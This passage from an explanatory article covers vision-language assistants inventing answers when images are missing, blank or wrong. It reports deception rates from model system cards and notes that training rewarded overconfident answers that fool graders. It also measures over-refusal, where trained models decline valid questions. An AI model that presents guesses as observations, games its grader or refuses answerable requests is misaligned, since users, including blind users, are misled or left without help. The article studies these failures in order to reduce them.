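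The report "I can see a cup" presents a guess as an observation, so it fails the standard of honesty used here, regardless of what a probe finds.

### "I see", "probably" and "I can't make out"

A percentage tells the user how likely a claim is, but not why it is uncertain. A cup might have a confidence of 66% because the photo is blurred or because the assistant is guessing from the place setting. The wording can make this clear:

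| Wording | Basis | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "I see a cup beside the plate." | The image | The cup is visible |
| "There is probably a cup behind the jug." | The setting | The jug blocks the view, and such tables usually have a cup |
| "I can't make out what is behind the jug." | Neither | The view is blocked, and the setting is a poor guide |
| "There is no cup on the table." | A complete search | The whole table is in clear view |

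"I see" should indicate that a claim is based on the image. A developer could reserve the phrase for claims that have passed a check against the image, or whose probability falls sharply when the software masks the relevant area. "Probably" is vague about the odds, and when a decision matters, it is better for the assistant to add its reason: "Place settings like this usually have a cup, but the jug hides that part of the table."

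If the assistant hedges every claim, the user can't tell which ones most need checking. In the example with 1,000 claims, suppose the user checks every claim marked "probably". If the assistant marks only the 200 uncertain ones, the user finds 68 false claims, about one for every three checks. If it marks all 1,000, the user has to make ten checks for each false claim, and may well stop paying attention to the word. Marking only the uncertain claims still leaves 32 false ones among the 800 that the assistant states plainly.

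A test that counts only confident errors would miss this harm, because an assistant that hedges every claim makes none. Testers should also report how often the assistant hedges claims that are true and well supported.

None of the calibration studies described here measured whether hedges change what users do. A trial could give people the same descriptions with no hedges, with hedges only on uncertain claims, or with hedges on every claim. It would record how often they accept false claims, reject true ones or ask for another photo.

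Blind participants would be especially important because they can't check a description against the picture. Hedging might suit both people who prefer fuller captions and people who prefer more accurate ones, because it keeps a doubtful object in the description but marks it as uncertain.

A screen-reading agent also has to keep the hedge through to its final report. If it shortens "shipping is probably free, but the page doesn't show it" to "free shipping" in its notes, a later step will treat the guess as a fact.

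## Training the assistant to decline

Sometimes an assistant has no basis for even a hedged claim, because the photo never arrived or a jug hides the part of the scene being asked about. The honest reply is then to decline or to say what is missing. Whether a model learns to do this depends largely on how its training scores guesses.

### How a score can reward guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

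p − (1 − p) × k

This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 3 when it is more than 75% sure. Plain accuracy, the most common test score, has k = 0, so the threshold is zero and any guess that could be right raises the expected score.

Suppose someone asks what colour a cup is, but the photo fails to upload, and guessing "white" would be right 40% of the time. Admitting that no photo arrived earns 0 points. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing earns 0.4 points on average when k = 0 but loses 1.4 when k = 3.

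The penalty relies on the model's confidence being realistic, and a co-occurrence prior can inflate that confidence. In the earlier invented example, an assistant was 90% confident in its claims about expected objects with weak evidence, but only 66% of those claims were true. With k = 3, it would still make all of these claims and lose an average of 0.36 points on each. Training could correct this, but only if it included enough such cases.

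The score also depends on whether the answer is right, not on whether the assistant saw anything. If someone asks the colour of a banana and the photo is missing, "yellow" may be right 95% of the time, so the score would reward a mirage with 0.8 points on average, even with k = 3. To reward honesty, a trainer has to know whether the evidence was there, and removing it deliberately is the simplest way to be sure.

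### Rewarding an honest admission

OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed network or hardware access that the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return errors, or removed something important from the request, such as the image. OpenAI suspected that reinforcement learning had taught earlier models to sound overconfident, because an answer that fools an imperfect grader earns a high reward.

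| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the images: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks: deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench: unanswerable questions declined | 44% | 53% |

The two models differ in many other ways, so this training may not explain the whole improvement. The first three tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a separate set of underspecified, ill-posed or unanswerable questions, the gain was only nine percentage points. The model may have learned to admit particular kinds of obstacle more than to recognise missing evidence in general. None of the four figures measures how often the model declined questions it could have answered.

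### When the answer format leaves no room to decline

The improvement did not carry over fully to later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5.2 Thinking with its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking:

| Deception rate | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
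| Ordinary user traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.2 usually followed such instructions instead of declining, which can account for the gap of about 35 points between the strict and lenient prompts. But the rate also rose by 20 points under the lenient prompts, so GPT-5.2 invented answers more often even when it was allowed to decline. It was deceptive less often than GPT-5.1 in ordinary traffic, so an overall deception rate reveals little about how a model responds to missing images.

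The 9% for gpt-5-thinking came from an earlier test that counted responses classified as deceptive, whereas OpenAI describes this test as measuring whether the model attempted an answer. The figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.1 was four times worse.

In the dining table example, the conflict arises if a user writes, "How many cups are on the table? Only output an integer," and the photo is missing. No integer would be an honest answer, because even "0" claims that the table has no cups. A developer can avoid the problem by allowing one more output, as in "an integer, or NO IMAGE", and making sure the software that reads the reply accepts it. The ReactBench results suggest that this would help, since Qwen3.5-27B made far fewer errors about erased objects when "there is no such object" was a listed answer.

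Training can also make a model less sensitive to instructions to answer directly. Ahmed and colleagues added such an instruction and measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages when the image was blank or wrong. The rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9% in the original model, but only from 13.9% to 15.6% in a version they had trained to decline.

### Tests of newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar test with a search tool. The model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but search is unavailable, and OpenAI counts how often the final message doesn't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The ratio doesn't show how common the failure is, since a drop from 50% to 5% would give the same ratio as a drop from 1% to 0.1%. Missing search results are also a different case from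 missing images, and GPT-5.2 did much worse on missing images than on broken tools.

Anthropic tests its models for what it calls input hallucination. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its results, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) scored 93.8% on prompts with missing context, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. On prompts that required a capability the model lacked, it scored 84.8%, compared with 61.8%. These figures aren't specific to images, but they suggest that even a strong model failed on about one in sixteen prompts with missing context.

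Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs. But on factual questions without sources, it declined less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was about the same. A model can evidently get better at noticing that an input is missing while becoming more willing to guess at facts, so developers need to measure the two separately.

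### How TIDE works

To supply the blank and mismatched images that ordinary training lacks, Ahmed and colleagues developed TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), published in October 2026. Its main stage shows the model each training question four times:

- With the right image, the target is the correct answer.
- With a black image, the target is a statement that the image is blank.
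- With a wrong image from the same field, such as a different chest X-ray, the target is a statement that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.
- With a wrong image from another field, such as a scanned document, the target is the same statement.

The loss gives the four cases equal weight:

loss = −¼ × [log p(answer | right image) + Σ log p(decline | other image)]

The sum runs over the three invalid images. Since the question stays the same, its wording can't tell the model whether to decline.

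An earlier stage trains only the projector, teaching it to match each question with its own image rather than four others. By itself, this stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. The researchers prove that a model that ignores the image can't be optimal under a related objective, but the proof doesn't cover the version they used. On development questions, the main stage alone lowered the mirage rate to 6.1%, and one run with both stages reached 6.0%. The four-way examples therefore seem to account for nearly all of the reduction.

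Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten base models in 15 training runs and tested each on 1,000 new questions. The models gave mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid images before training and 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate also fell from 38.0% to 5.2% on MMStar, a separate benchmark whose invalid images were made in a different way.

GPT-5.5 judged the answers using a caption of the image the model had received. In a sample that people also labelled, it caught nearly all the mirages, but people agreed with only about 60% of its flags. The true mirage rates are therefore probably lower than reported, both before and after training.

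Further experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B show which examples mattered. The middle three columns give mirage rates.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
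| All four kinds of image | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training only on the right images taught the model to answer almost every time, whatever it received. Fine-tuning an assistant on ordinary question-and-answer data could have the same effect. Adding blank images to the training data taught the model to decline only blank images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions didn't transfer well to invalid images either.

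The training to decline carried over to new fields. When the researchers left one of the ten fields out of training and tested the model on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% after training on all ten.

### Why a wrong image of the right kind is hardest

TIDE cut the mirage rate, averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 73.9% to 0.4% for blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% for images from another field. For wrong images from the same field, the rate fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. The three image types ranked in the same order in all 15 runs.

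A model can reject a black rectangle without reading the question, and it needs only a rough idea of the question to reject a street scene paired with a query about a biopsy. Another patient's chest X-ray is much harder to reject because it shows ribs, lungs and a heart, as the right one would, so the model has to check whether the particular thing in the question is there. When Ahmed and colleagues tested the model on fields it hadn't trained on, chest X-rays were among those where it did worst.

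People found these cases hard too. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to same-field images, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank ones. Training on random wrong images gave almost the same result as training on closely related ones (16.2% compared with 17.0%), so how closely related the images were didn't seem to matter.

In ordinary use, an assistant sometimes can't tell from an image that it is the wrong one. "Is the heart enlarged?" is a reasonable question about any chest X-ray, and the X-ray may contain no sign that it belongs to another patient. An audit of 3,000 same-field training pairs found only two where the wrong image plausibly showed what the question asked about, so such cases can't explain many of TIDE's remaining errors. But a hospital would still need software that checks the patient's identity against the file. Likewise, a screen-reading agent needs a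 time stamp to detect an old screenshot, because an old checkout page may look normal.

### What false abstention costs

After TIDE, models also declined more questions even when they had the right image. In the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in their random starting point, the false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, compared with 2.6% in the original model. The runs with the fewest mirages declined most often. One run of InternVL3-8B cut its mirage rate to 2.9% but declined 44.3% of valid questions.

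Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how often inputs are invalid. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests come with a blank or wrong image, and training cuts mirages from 60% to 10% of those. Training then prevents 10 false reports. At the measured rates, the trained assistant would wrongly decline between 34 and 245 of the 980 valid requests. The original model would have declined about 25, so the increase is between 9 and 220. At the average rate of 14.8%, the increase is about 120, or 12 extra refusals for each false report prevented.

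If 200 of the 1,000 requests were invalid, training would prevent 100 false reports and cause about 98 extra refusals at the same rates. The tradeoff would be much worse if ordinary software had already caught the missing and blank files. If the 20 remaining invalid images were all of the right kind, the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggest that training would prevent fewer than three false reports and still cause about 120 extra refusals.

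A refusal does less harm when the answer would have been wrong anyway. After TIDE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered an average of 49.1% of valid questions correctly, up from 47.0%, but extra practice on these kinds of question raises accuracy by itself. On the development questions, the model's accuracy was 56.2% after training on the right images alone and 51.8% after training on all four kinds of image. A fair estimate of the loss from learning to decline is therefore about four percentage points.

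The scoring rule at the start of this section gives declining a score of zero. If a user then has to find and send another photo, declining should also carry a penalty, c. Answering then has the higher expected score when p is greater than (k − c)/(1 + k), so with k = 3 and c = 0.5 the threshold drops from 75% to 62.5%. The threshold should probably differ between a tool that a blind person uses to check for a hot cup and one that writes captions for holiday photos.

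Developers can move the threshold for declining after training. Ahmed and colleagues lowered the score of the word that begins a refusal, and in one run this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%. Because this adjustment is easy to make, a single mirage rate is nearly meaningless unless it is reported with the false abstention rate.

Two simpler methods need no training. Telling the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when the image didn't support an answer reduced mirages to 7.0% but raised false abstention to 38.0%. A filter based on SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, reduced mirages to 6.0% with 25.8% false abstention, about as good as TIDE. TIDE left the model with more right answers on valid images (45.4%, versus 38.4% for the filter), because a filter can only discard answers. The filter also worked less well for most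 of the other models, which gave more mirages to begin with.

### Declining for the right reason

A refusal doesn't prove that a model detected what was missing. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,158 questions that can't be answered from their images. Some need outside knowledge, some assume something the image contradicts, some ask for a subjective judgement, and some are too vague. On average, the 28 models tested declined 21.3% of the questions.

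That figure is low partly because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. The benchmark also has no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision had the highest refusal rate, 55.3%, but the lowest scores for helpfulness and for the quality of its reasons. QVQ-72B, which isn't much smaller, declined only 7.4% of questions, so size doesn't explain the difference.

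In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons models give for refusing. They gave three open models 900 MoHoBench questions and had a language model sort the refusals into those that cited missing evidence, those that cited safety and those that gave no clear reason. They then added different instructions to the same questions.

Instructing the models to refuse if the image lacked evidence increased refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. A vaguer instruction, to refuse if the request "should not be answered", increased them by 18 to 41 points. The vaguer instruction had the larger effect on InternVL3-2B, so some of the increase probably came from a greater readiness to refuse rather than better recognition of missing evidence. Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about eight points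 in the two InternVL models and raised them by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A developer who relies on such a prompt therefore needs to test its wording and position on each model.

Training had a stronger effect. After supervised training on sample responses, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate rose from 34.7% to 94.9% with no added instruction. But with some methods, many replies contained both a refusal and an attempted answer, including a third of InternVL3-2B's replies in the worst case.

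None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to "Explain what is in the image." TIDE's false abstention rates are much worse, but its test is far harder. The "Explain" request is so unlike the training questions that a model could tell them apart by wording alone. It might have learned to refuse any question that sounds vague or philosophical without looking at the picture. TIDE asks the same question with the right image and with wrong ones, so a model can do well only by using the image. A similar control for MoHoBench would pair each question with an image that answers it, wherever such an image could exist.

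### From a wrong image to a missing cup

A model that has learned to reject a wrong image may still report a cup that isn't in a photo of a dining table. The evidence so far suggests that learning to reject wrong images does little to prevent this kind of error. Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to check whether answers depend on the image. The model scored 56.2% before TIDE and 56.7% after, a difference well within the margin of error. This evidence is only indirect, because HallusionBench isn't limited to objects that are expected in a scene but absent.

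They also tried the reverse, training the same model on LRV-Instruction, which includes false assumptions about valid images. The model still gave mirages for 73.9% of blank and wrong images. Two earlier results fit this pattern. Qwen3-VL-32B almost never made up answers about black images but still reported a fifth of the objects that were expected but absent. Jedi-7B rarely refused a request for a single missing item, despite its training on unrelated screenshots.

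This is probably because a wrong image conflicts with the whole question, while an image of a table without a cup fits a question about a cup almost perfectly. A model that has, in effect, learned to check whether the image fits the question would therefore answer. The co-occurrence prior makes the fit seem even better, because photos of a cup on a table usually also contain plates and forks.

The right response is also different. If the whole table is in clear view and has no cup on it, the assistant should say so, and training it to decline would replace one error with another. This also affects the choice of training questions, because "What colour is the cup?" has no answer if the photo shows only a bicycle, while "Is there a cup?" can be answered "no".

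A training set for the missing-cup error could use three versions of each photo with the same question, "What colour is the cup?" In the first, the cup is visible, and the target answer is its colour. In the second, the cup is gone, and the target is "There is no cup on the table." In the third, a jug hides that part of the table, and the target is "I can't see whether there is a cup, because a jug is in the way." The set would need the same versions for umbrellas and other unexpected objects, or the model could learn always to deny that there is a cup. HalluVL-DPO covers the first two cases but not the third. The six-question test described earlier, with a jug added to some photos, would show whether the model had learned to tell the three cases apart.

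### Answering the part that can be answered

A missing detail rarely makes a whole image useless. If someone asks what is on the table and a jug hides one corner, an assistant that replies "I can't answer this question" leaves out the plate, fork, knife and napkin it can see. It would do better to name those items and say which part of the table is hidden.

The scoring rule can encourage this if the scorer applies it to each claim. Suppose a user asks the agent at the checkout page for the kettle's price, the delivery address and the shipping cost. The agent is 98% sure of the price and the address, but only 50% sure that shipping is free. With k = 3, the expected scores are:

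| Reply | Scored claim by claim | Scored as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all three | 0.84 | −1.08 |
| Gives the price and address, declines on shipping | 1.84 | 0 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a reply counts as right only if all three answers are right, and leaving any of them out counts as declining. The answers' chances of being right are assumed to be independent. Under this scoring, the useful partial answer scores no higher than the useless reply, so training does not favor it. The partial answer clearly scores best when each claim is scored separately.

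Testers can mistake a partial answer for a contradiction when they measure refusal. Suresh and colleagues flag any reply that contains both refusal language and a real attempt to answer. Some of these replies contradict themselves, as in "I can't see a cup, but it is white." Others might decline one part of a question and answer another, which an honest assistant should often do. To tell them apart, a tester has to check whether the refusal and the answer concern the same claim.

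The assistant can describe the image it received even when that image is entirely wrong. TIDE's training targets are fixed sentences that don't do this, although the study's judge accepts a description of the wrong image as an honest response. A reply such as "This is an X-ray of a hand, so I can't tell you about the lungs" takes hardly longer to read than a plain refusal, and it lets the user know which file to replace.
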